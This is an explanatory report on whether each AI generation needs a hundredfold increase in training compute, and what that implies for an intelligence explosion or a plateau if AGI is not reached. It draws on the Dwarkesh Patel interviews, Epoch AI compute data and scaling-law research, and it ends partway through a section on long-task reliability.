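# Hundredfold compute growth per AI generation: the chance of an intelligence explosion, and what follows if AGI is missed

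## What is the argument about hundredfold generations?

The hundredfold-generation argument consists of two claims about AI progress, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to two AI researchers in the March 2024 interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. Patel suggested that each new generation of AI models needs about a hundred times more computation than the one before, so AI that improves AI would have to do it slowly and at great cost. The second claim is that the world can afford only a few more generations at that rate, so if human-level AI has not arrived by about "GPT-7", the next generation will be out of reach and progress will stall for a long time.

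### Compute, generations and AGI

The argument is about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, which consist of a huge number of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text in small fragments (tokens) and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* explains that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. A developer can therefore spend extra compute on a bigger model, more text, or both.

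A training run takes a building full of chips working for months. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Even with the later H100 chip, which is about three times as good, a run a hundred times larger would need some 800,000 chips for months.

Developers pay for more compute because it has worked. A larger model can store more patterns, more text gives it more patterns to find, and its prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as compute rises. The curve is regular enough that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's final performance from smaller models, as the pro-scaling speaker points out in the dialogue *Will scaling work*. In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2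 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, while admitting that the comparison with human ability is very imperfect.

In this debate, a generation means a whole-number step in the GPT series, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI has historically raised training compute about a hundredfold with each generation, except for GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5...* People in the field measure this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude.

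New models improve partly through more compute and partly through better methods and data, which let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. This second kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress, and effective compute combines it with the raw count of operations. Suppose a developer buys ten times more compute, and over the same period its researchers find methods that need only a tenth of the compute for any given result. The two gains multiply to a hundredfold increase in effective compute, so the new model is about as capable as one trained with the old methods on a hundred times more compute.

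Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as a capable human. Aschenbrenner uses a more specific test, whether a system could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. That job matters most in this debate because automating it could lead to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next.

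Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained the mechanism to Patel in a June 2023 interview, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, starting with computer chips. While the computing power that a dollar buys rose a millionfold, the labour needed to keep up the improvement rose 18-fold. A millionfold is about twenty doublings and 18-fold is a little over four, so each doubling of labour went with four to five doublings of computing power. If AI programs do the labour, twice the computing power runs twice as many of them. That adds far more labour than the next doubling requires, so each doubling comes sooner than the last.

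Shulman expected software to lead because better software can run immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards. An intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms alone, with a fixed stock of chips, is called a software intelligence explosion. Shulman also thought the process would begin well before AGI, around the point where AI contributes as much to AI research as human researchers do.

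### The March 2024 exchange

Patel's two guests were Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, and Trenton Bricken, who studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic. About 37 minutes in, Patel asked whether the expense of training new models would dampen an intelligence explosion. Twenty years earlier, he said, people had imagined a program that rewrote its own code and immediately became smarter. A modern system would have to train a successor, and Patel supposed that by the time AI could do AI research, models would be two to four orders of magnitude bigger in compute or effective compute.

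Douglas agreed that retraining would act as a brake. He said the code for training a model is typically short and simple, so an AI could not make itself much smarter by rewriting that code and would have to go through training. He did not estimate how strong the brake would be. He urged people to measure how much of a software engineer's job AI can take over and project the trend. The question and answer were both about speed, and neither man said that retraining rules out an explosion.

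At about the one-hour mark, Patel asked whether the others accepted a "narrow window" for the intelligence explosion. The three had already agreed that progress comes from many researchers finding many small improvements and is unlikely to come from one sudden discovery. Patel said that if each generation has to be a hundred times bigger than the last and AGI has not come by GPT-7, the world is "stuck with GPT-7 level models for a long time", because training them would already consume a significant fraction of the economy and nobody could pay for GPT-8.

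Bricken recognised this as Shulman's argument. Douglas said he generally accepted it and added another reason, which was that each further tenfold increase in compute seemed to him to bring less improvement than the one before. The improvement was mostly in reliability, and reasoning seemed to improve more slowly. Reliability matters a good deal for long tasks, since a system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish ten steps in a row about 35% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time for a system that gets each step right 99% of the time.

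Patel called this a bearish sign, but Douglas soon argued that this was too pessimistic. If GPT-4 cost about $100 million, then runs of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion all looked plausible for private companies, and a national consortium might manage $1 trillion. Even jumps smaller than the past ones would produce very smart, very reliable agents. Patel then raised an objection to his own argument. Human brains learn from far less data than language models do, so an algorithm as efficient as the brain's might produce AGI even after spending had reached its limit. Bricken was unsure what to make of the comparison, because evolution has wired a lot into the brain before any learning starts.

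In a quick, informal exchange, Patel said that a generation takes two orders of magnitude more compute "or at least more effective compute". The two versions would cost very different amounts, so the ambiguity affects everything built on the claim. The table starts from Douglas's $100 million and holds the price of compute fixed.

| Generation | Cost if compute alone grows a hundredfold | Cost if compute grows tenfold and algorithms improve tenfold |
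|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $100 million | $100 million |
| GPT-5 | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| GPT-6 | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| GPT-7 | $100 trillion | $100 billion |
| GPT-8 | $10,000 trillion | $1 trillion |

Shulman put the whole world economy at about $100 trillion a year. If each generation's progress came only from spending more on compute, GPT-7 would cost that entire sum, and the last affordable model would be GPT-6 at best. A cut-off between GPT-7 and GPT-8 makes sense only if better algorithms or cheaper chips provide about half of each generation's progress. The exact generation chosen as the cut-off therefore deserves little weight. A forum post titled *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* makes nearly the same argument but puts the cut-off two generations earlier.

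### Shulman's version and its successors

In the 2023 interview, Patel again brought up the cost of scaling. GPT-4 had already cost $50 million or $100 million, and scaling up by another four or five orders of magnitude would cost trillions of dollars. He asked whether AI would become good enough to help with AI research before the money ran out. Shulman thought it probably would. He expected companies to take each step as long as the last one had paid off, and he thought the final payoff would be enormous because the world pays $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year in wages. He considered a $100 billion training run definitely feasible, but said a trillion-dollar run would need many new chip factories.

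Shulman also described how progress could stall. Spending could climb to $100 billion, after which software progress stops over the following years and the supply of physicists and other scientists moving into AI runs out. Further progress would then depend on the "slow grind" of economic and population growth. He said the rapid shift of resources into AI is a one-time thing.

Nobody knows how much compute AGI requires, so Shulman spread his probability roughly evenly over the orders of magnitude between what early computers could do and what a brute-force imitation of evolution would need, which he took as an upper bound. The field had covered more than twenty orders of magnitude since 1952, a little under half of them after 2010, at about four times the earlier pace. He estimated that the current scale-up would cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude in roughly ten years.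 That puts about half of the remaining probability in that decade and spreads the rest over the slower period that follows, however long it lasts. Shulman treated this short period of rapid scaling mainly as a reason to expect advanced AI soon.

Aschenbrenner reached the same view in June 2024, in an addendum to *From GPT-4 to AGI* headed "It's this decade or bust". He had once thought it a fallacy to single out the present decade, but changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than calendar years. He estimated that the field would gain about five orders of magnitude in four years and more than ten over the decade. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, had delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade at its fastest.

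Aschenbrenner was more explicit than Shulman about which sources of progress run out. Spending can rise until a cluster costs $100 billion or $1 trillion, but after that it can grow only as fast as the economy, about 2% a year. Tailoring chips to AI has improved them a lot, but that can be done only once. Algorithms should keep improving, but more slowly, because most of the best technical people will already be working on AI and the research workforce cannot keep multiplying. He called this last point the most uncertain of the three. He expected progress after the early 2030s to be "a slow slog", several times slower than before.

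Patel restated the argument in June 2025 in an essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner" (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). Training compute for the leading systems had been growing more than fourfold a year, or about a hundredfold every three years and four months. Patel argued that limits on chips, electricity and training's share of the economy would all rule out that pace after 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from algorithms, where the easy discoveries would also be running out.

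He kept the slogan "this decade or bust" and softened it in the same breath: what he meant was a lower probability per year. In technical terms that is a fall in the hazard rate, the chance that AGI arrives in the next year given that it has not arrived yet. The change from 2024 is substantial. A world "stuck" at GPT-7 has a plateau, a long period in which the best models improve much more slowly than before, whereas a lower hazard rate leaves AGI possible in any later year. Patel's own even-odds date for AI that learns on the job as well as a human was 2032, outside the window he had just drawn. (His forecasts have since moved a long way: Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects superintelligence by 2030.)

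### The premises

Put together from these statements, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Each generation needs about a hundred times more training compute than the last.
2. Each hundredfold step buys only a limited gain in capability.
3. Only a few more such steps are affordable.
4. AI cannot replace those steps by improving its own software.
5. So if the affordable steps end without AGI, a plateau follows.

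The doubt about an intelligence explosion rests on premises 1 and 4. If a new generation needed little extra compute, an AI could train one successor after another with little delay. If better software could replace extra compute, the hundredfold requirement would hardly matter. Even a developer with unlimited funds would have to wait for chips, power stations and training runs, so the doubt doesn't depend on whether the money runs out.

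The plateau depends on premises 2, 3 and 4. If each step brought an enormous gain, the last few affordable steps would probably be enough for AGI, and if many steps were left, the ceiling would be too far off to worry about. The steps would still end if the factor were thirty or three hundred instead of one hundred, but after a different number of generations.

These premises involve two kinds of return that are easy to confuse. Premise 2 concerns the return to scale, which is how much capability improves when training compute is multiplied by a given amount. Premise 4 depends largely on the return to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, for instance, doubling cumulative research effort makes AI software four times as efficient. Douglas's remark about reasoning was about the return to scale, while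 Shulman's feedback loop depends on the return to research effort. Extra compute could improve capability less than hoped even if researchers, human or artificial, still found better algorithms at a good rate.

The two halves of the argument also need different versions of Premise 4. Doubting an explosion requires the premise to hold even for AI that does research as well as people do. Shulman and Aschenbrenner both reject that version; Aschenbrenner thought that millions of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Expecting a plateau requires the premise to hold only for the weaker AI that exists when the affordable steps run out, provided that human researchers cannot make up the difference either. Both men could therefore expect an explosion if the scale-up succeeds and a long period of slow progress if it falls short.

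## Has each new generation really used a hundred times more compute?

The hundredfold step fits OpenAI's first four GPT models well, but no later model with a usable estimate. All the figures below except the guess about Claude Mythos come from Epoch AI, which keeps a database of training compute. They cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with predecessor | Confidence |
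|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 1.8e19 | – | Fairly firm |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.9e21 | about 105× | Fairly firm |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | about 160× | Fairly firm |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | about 70× | Moderate |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1e26 | about 10× | Low; another Epoch list has 6.4e25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | no figure | probably less than GPT-4.5 | Direction likely, size unknown |
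| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | about 12× Grok 2 | Moderate; another Epoch list has 4.6e26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | about 1.4× Grok 3 | Moderate to low |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | about 9× Claude 3 Opus | Speculative |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | 5e26 to 1e27 | about 3× to 7× Claude Opus 4 | Outsiders' guesses |

The early estimates are accurate enough to check the hundredfold claim. OpenAI published the size of its first three models, and Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the chips used and the length of the training run. Even if the GPT-4 figure were wrong by a factor of three, GPT-4 would still have used roughly 20 to 200 times as much compute as GPT-3.

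Later estimates are less reliable because the companies disclose less. Epoch AI infers some of them from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its two estimates of GPT-4.5's compute differ by a factor of three.

The 1e27 figure for Claude Mythos is an outsider's guess. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *My picture of the present in AI*, first suggested it from Anthropic's overall chip supply, then lowered it to about 5e26. Amazon's Rainier data center had about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in November 2025. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic used a third of them for three months at 30% of their theoretical speed. A commenter on the post assumed 300,000 chips at 40% and arrived at 1.3e27. Neither knew how many chips Anthropic had set aside, and their different assumptions about that number account for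 most of the gap between the two estimates.

The table omits GPT-6, the Claude Fable models and Gemini 4 because their developers have not disclosed training compute. An Epoch AI summary still online in September 2026 lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. A hundred times GPT-4's training compute would be about 2e27 FLOP, four times Grok 4's and twice the higher guess for Mythos.

### How the early steps got so large

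Much of the early growth was OpenAI catching up with the rest of the field. GPT-1 was small for its day. In May 2018, a month before GPT-1 came out, another developer released an image-recognition model, ResNeXt-101, that had taken almost 500 times as much compute. OpenAI could therefore raise its own compute a hundredfold in eight months without training an unusually large model. GPT-3 was the first in the series to set a compute record in Epoch AI's data, using about three times the previous maximum.

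After that OpenAI had no more catching up to do. Its training compute grew about 4.5 times a year over the almost three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, in line with the whole field. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of 4 to 5 times a year from 2010 to May 2024, and its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020. At that pace, compute grows a hundredfold between major releases three years apart but only fivefold between releases a year apart, so the size of the step depends as much on the release schedule as on anything technical.

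Growth since GPT-4 seems to have been somewhat slower. Grok 4 used about 24 times GPT-4's compute and came out 28 months later, so compute grew about 3.9 times a year. The guesses for Mythos imply 2.8 to 3.5 times a year. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt had predicted future growth of perhaps 3.5 times a year, partly because companies other than xAI had not kept any model in service that used much more compute than GPT-4.

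The answer also depends on whether one tracks the largest training runs or the best models, which for a while were often different. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that without clearly outperforming the best models from rival companies.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

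OpenAI did try to continue the old pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. It involved a large run of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training comes afterwards and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

GPT-4.5 seems to have improved on GPT-4 about as much as its extra compute should have allowed. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were all released within eight months, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as that relationship implied for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. Many people still found it disappointing, and Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer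 that OpenAI probably thought it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

But OpenAI had meanwhile found a cheaper way to improve a model. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Then they began building reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. In its illustrative figures, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, so tripling post-training costs another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for pretraining.

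Epoch AI also estimated that the reasoning methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance. That estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark, but even a much smaller reduction would have made it an easy choice to concentrate on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI did this, and the resulting GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, probably with less training compute.

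OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or to something larger. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long, because post-training at that scale needs many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at coding. Chips were also scarce. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 of them at the start of 2025, and that a run of 1e27 FLOP would have tied up around half for three months. He thought this would have been "pretty irresponsible" when OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments.

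Total development compute probably rose from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, even though the final training run shrank. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs and serving users. Anyone who looks only at final runs will therefore underestimate how much compute the improvement took.

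Epoch AI did not expect the shift to last. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, using far more compute than for GPT-5 and probably more than for GPT-4.5.

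GPT-6 is now out, and its main version, GPT-6 Astra, led Epoch AI's capability ranking in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*). OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute the model used, so the prediction is hard to check, but the indirect signs favour it. Greenblatt attributed much of the improvement in Mythos, and in an OpenAI model then being developed as Spud, to larger or better pretraining. Hardware was also less of an obstacle than it had been a year earlier. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) describes a site that could have completed a run a hundred times GPT-4's size in about five months if its owner had used it for nothing else.

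### Raw compute, effective compute and the name on the model

Patel's "hundred times" could refer to raw training compute, effective compute, or OpenAI's habit of saving whole version numbers for very large steps. The third reading is the least useful because OpenAI has dropped the habit. GPT-6 arrived about thirteen months after GPT-5, and at the long-run rate of growth, compute rises only about sixfold in that time. A forecast about "GPT-7" therefore no longer specifies an amount of compute, and testing Patel's argument requires restating it in FLOP. If GPT-4 took 2e25 FLOP, then GPT-5, GPT-6 and GPT-7 would take 2e27, 2e29 and 2e31 under the old numbering.

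Raw compute determines the cost of training, but the cost grows more slowly than the compute. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and compute by a factor of 5. Most of the difference comes from chips that do more work per dollar. If both trends hold, each hundredfold step in compute will cost about 36 times as much as the one before.

Effective compute is a better guide to capability, and it grows much faster. The table shows how many years a hundredfold increase takes under different assumptions.

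| Growth in training compute | Raw compute only | With algorithms improving 3× a year | With algorithms improving 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 2.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 3.5× a year | 3.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 2.5× a year | 5.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |

Fivefold growth is the trend since 2020. The lowest rate, 2.5 times, is how fast the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. Growth in training compute might have to slow to about that rate if training runs cannot keep using a growing share of the chips.

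Such a slowdown would add two years to each generation if "a hundred times" means raw compute, but about three months if it means effective compute and algorithmic progress is fast. The argument about a plateau is therefore much stronger under the raw-compute reading. But the last two columns are based on the assumption that gains from algorithms and compute multiply, which researchers have disputed since late 2025.

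### Do better algorithms need larger runs?

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho collected estimates with central values from 3× to 20× per year and error bars from 1.1× to 300×. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

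One common method is to pick a level of performance and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it fell across successive models. Few models have both a known compute figure and comparable test scores, so a single odd pair can distort the result. One such fit found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and time. Ho used one that treated all companies as having equally good methods at any given date, but now concedes that this is clearly false and could have made the estimate much too high or much too low.

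Individual comparisons give some evidence that progress is fast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from August 2025, does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about the same training compute. Ho estimates that this implies algorithmic progress of 2 to 5 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three more estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, one of them from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, but expresses scepticism about what they mean.

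Ho's more basic worry was that model designs have changed too little to explain a tenfold efficiency gain every year. At that rate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. Ho thought the rest of the gain probably came from better training data, from algorithms that help more at larger scale, or from both.

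The evidence on scale comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Earlier work had put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments, training models with and without a given innovation to see how much compute it saved. At small scale, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from the wider literature that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. The combined gain is less than a hundredfold, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

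They then trained models at a range of sizes and found that a few innovations save more compute in larger runs. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind the GPT models. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. If the trend continues to 1e23 FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times, though part of that comes from "Chinchilla rebalancing", a change in how developers divide compute between more parameters and more text. Most of the other innovations gave about the same small saving at every size.

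If this is right, better algorithms cannot fully replace compute. A gain of 22,000 times over eleven years is about 2.5 times a year, but the gain available at small scale is at most about 1.5 times a year. A laboratory that trained only small models over that period would have missed most of the progress. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute would then overstate how fast a developer can improve once its training runs stop growing.

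Ho gives the result a lot of weight but does not consider it settled. The experiments used between 1e13 and 1e18 FLOP, and under 1e17 for LSTMs, so the headline figure depends on extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also took their estimate of the gains from better data from earlier literature and left out post-training. Better data and post-training may be the improvements that matter most now. Ho notes that models got better over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by algorithms that need scale.

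The result also calls for caution because a company that already trains at 5e26 FLOP would keep the Transformer's benefit at that scale even if its runs never grew again. It would lose only future methods that help in larger runs but not in its current ones. Nobody knows how many such methods there are. The experiments show that two of the biggest past advances were of this kind, which is a reason for concern, but two is a small sample.

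Cheap models that match expensive ones look like strong evidence that algorithms can replace compute, but some of that evidence is misleading. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025, used about one seventieth of GPT-4.5's compute. It scored slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number: 140 against 137 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with overlapping margins of error. A developer can sometimes achieve such savings by training a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of its training compute. The usual accounting ignores what the larger model cost. Distillation therefore helps companies that are catching up much more than it helps a leader, who has no better model to copy. (It's unclear how much of Kimi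 K2's efficiency came from this.)

### A choice or a requirement?

Premise 1 fairly describes how OpenAI chose to scale from 2018 to 2023, but a new generation does not require a hundred times more compute. GPT-5 is the clearest counterexample, because it was better than its predecessor and probably had a smaller training run. The best models kept improving for three years after GPT-4, while the largest training runs with public estimates used far less than a hundred times GPT-4's compute.

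Even if GPT-5 was a special case, that would not show that each generation needs a hundred times more compute. A defender of the premise could argue that reasoning methods saved compute only because developers had been using so little of it for post-training, and that this saving is available only once. That is a good reason to think that progress needs more compute. Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6 rests on the same reasoning, and the work on scale-dependent algorithms also suggests that progress would suffer if training runs stopped growing. But a step of ten or twenty times might still produce a worthwhile new model.

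The more defensible premise is that frontier progress has so far depended on steady growth in compute, for experiments as well as final training runs. That growth has not stopped. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on compute was rising threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. No leading company has tried to hold its compute fixed, so we cannot tell from the record since GPT-4 how far a developer could get on fixed compute by improving algorithms alone.

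This weaker premise gives less support to doubts about an intelligence explosion than Patel's original did. An AI system that develops its own successor would not need a training run a hundred times larger, since a smaller increase in compute, or better post-training of an existing model, can already yield a more capable system. The plateau argument still applies in a different form, because companies can increase compute by only a limited number of orders of magnitude, whether in large steps or small ones. The number in a model's name is a poor guide to how many are left.

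## How much capability does a hundredfold increase buy?

A limit on compute growth would matter little if each hundredfold increase brought a huge gain in capability. The size of the gain depends heavily on the measure. Under the standard formula for planning training runs, a hundredfold increase removes slightly more than half of a model's avoidable prediction error, though its total error barely changes. If the model also makes half as many mistakes per step of a long task, it can complete tasks about twice as long.

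### What the scaling laws predict

When a model predicts text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a better model has a lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the results:

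L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training text, where A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from the data. These two terms add up to the reducible loss, the only part that more compute can remove.

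Training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. With C fixed, a developer who makes the model larger must train it on less text, so one term shrinks while the other grows. Their sum is smallest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. To keep that balance as compute rises, N has to grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). Putting these back into the formula gives the same power for both terms:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

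The original estimates were a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, which makes the exponent −0.155. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore cuts the reducible loss to 100^−0.155, or 49%, of its previous value.

Those estimates were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula's constants fitted them poorly. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the cause was an optimisation routine that had stopped too early. The corrected values, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give an exponent of −0.178, so a hundredfold increase in compute leaves 44% of the reducible loss. The correction makes a big difference to how much text a model of a given size should be trained on, but not to the return to scale.

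The table applies the corrected formula to GPT-4's training compute and to hundredfold steps above and below it. The last column converts the loss into the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Generation under the old numbering | Reducible loss | Total loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2e23 | about GPT-3 | 0.190 | 2.01 | 13.4% |
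| 2e25 | GPT-4 | 0.084 | 1.90 | 14.9% |
| 2e27 | GPT-5 | 0.037 | 1.85 | 15.7% |
| 2e29 | GPT-6 | 0.016 | 1.83 | 16.0% |
| 2e31 | GPT-7 | 0.007 | 1.82 | 16.1% |

These are not the real losses of OpenAI's models, which used different data and better methods. The lower rows also extrapolate far beyond the original experiments, whose largest model had 16 billion parameters. The formula's ideal model at GPT-4's compute would have about 450 billion. The exact form of the equation matters when extrapolating that far. *Skaling* (2026) tests a modified version that mostly extrapolates better, in one case with about a sixth of the error on the most distant predictions.

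The general pattern has held up well. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes loss as falling smoothly and predictably with compute. It also says developers sometimes train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the formula, because a small model is cheaper to run. They accept a somewhat higher loss than they could have reached with the same compute.

### Ord's scaling paradox

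The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that the returns on these same curves are very poor. Companies plot them on logarithmic axes, which turns them into straight lines that suggest steady progress, and the horizontal axis covers many more orders of magnitude than the vertical one. On OpenAI's original chart from 2020, loss halved from 6 to 3 while compute rose a millionfold. If accuracy means 1 divided by loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it required grew that steeply.

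Ord's millionfold figure for total loss is compatible with reducible loss halving at each hundredfold step. The 2020 formula has no term for unpredictable text, so it describes total loss, and it predicts a fall of about 21% when compute rises a hundredfold. In the later formula, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 to 90 times more compute. Total loss can never halve again from GPT-4's level, because almost all of it comes from unpredictable text. Ord also noticed that loss in the 2022 study bends away from a straight line, and he took this as a sign that returns are even worse than a power law. The fixed floor set by unpredictable text would produce such a bend even if the reducible loss followed a perfect power law.

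He thinks better algorithms do not much change how much capability a hundredfold increase in compute adds. They cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, but the compute needed for each further improvement rises as steeply as before. This matches most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but not the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs grew with scale.

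Ord acknowledged that AI had improved quickly. He thought scaling had worked because companies had so much room to increase spending, and because a system that could do more than half of the world's work would justify the spending even if the returns to scaling were terrible. His argument is therefore a good reason to accept Premise 2 as a claim about cost. It also makes the limits on spending more important, since progress that depends on multiplying the inputs has to slow when they stop multiplying.

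By November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, doubted that "if you just 100x the scale, everything would be transformed", according to the blog post "AGI, ASI, A*I". He did not quantify the gain he did expect. A hundredfold increase could be well worth buying without transforming everything, so his remark is mainly a reason to be less confident that one more step will produce AGI.

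### From fewer errors to longer tasks

The main reply to Ord is that loss, a model's average prediction error, is a poor measure of usefulness. Customers pay for finished work, and a small drop in loss may come with a large increase in how much work a model can finish.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide this too, because no score can exceed 100%. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) predicted that beyond about 1e27 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute would add less than one percentage point on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Shukla assumed an S-shaped curve, anchored it to two models and treated a score of 90% as a stand-in for AGI. But scores on any test flatten near the maximum, even if models are still improving at harder tasks, so the predicted flattening is weak evidence that capability gains from compute will stall.

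Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked at long tasks instead. Suppose a task has t steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is p^t. Setting this equal to 0.5 and solving for t gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

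A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one that gets 99.5% right has the same chance on a 138-step task. When errors are rare, ln(p), where p is the chance of getting a step right, almost equals minus the error rate, so the task length t is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the task length. The better model would score only half a percentage point higher on a test of single steps.

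Douglas's remark that each tenfold increase in compute mostly adds reliability fits this pattern. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% reliability may hardly be noticeable in a chatbot that answers single questions, but it matters a great deal for an agent that has to work alone for hours.

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether larger models can carry out longer tasks. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from errors in execution. The models came from two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and ranged from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters.

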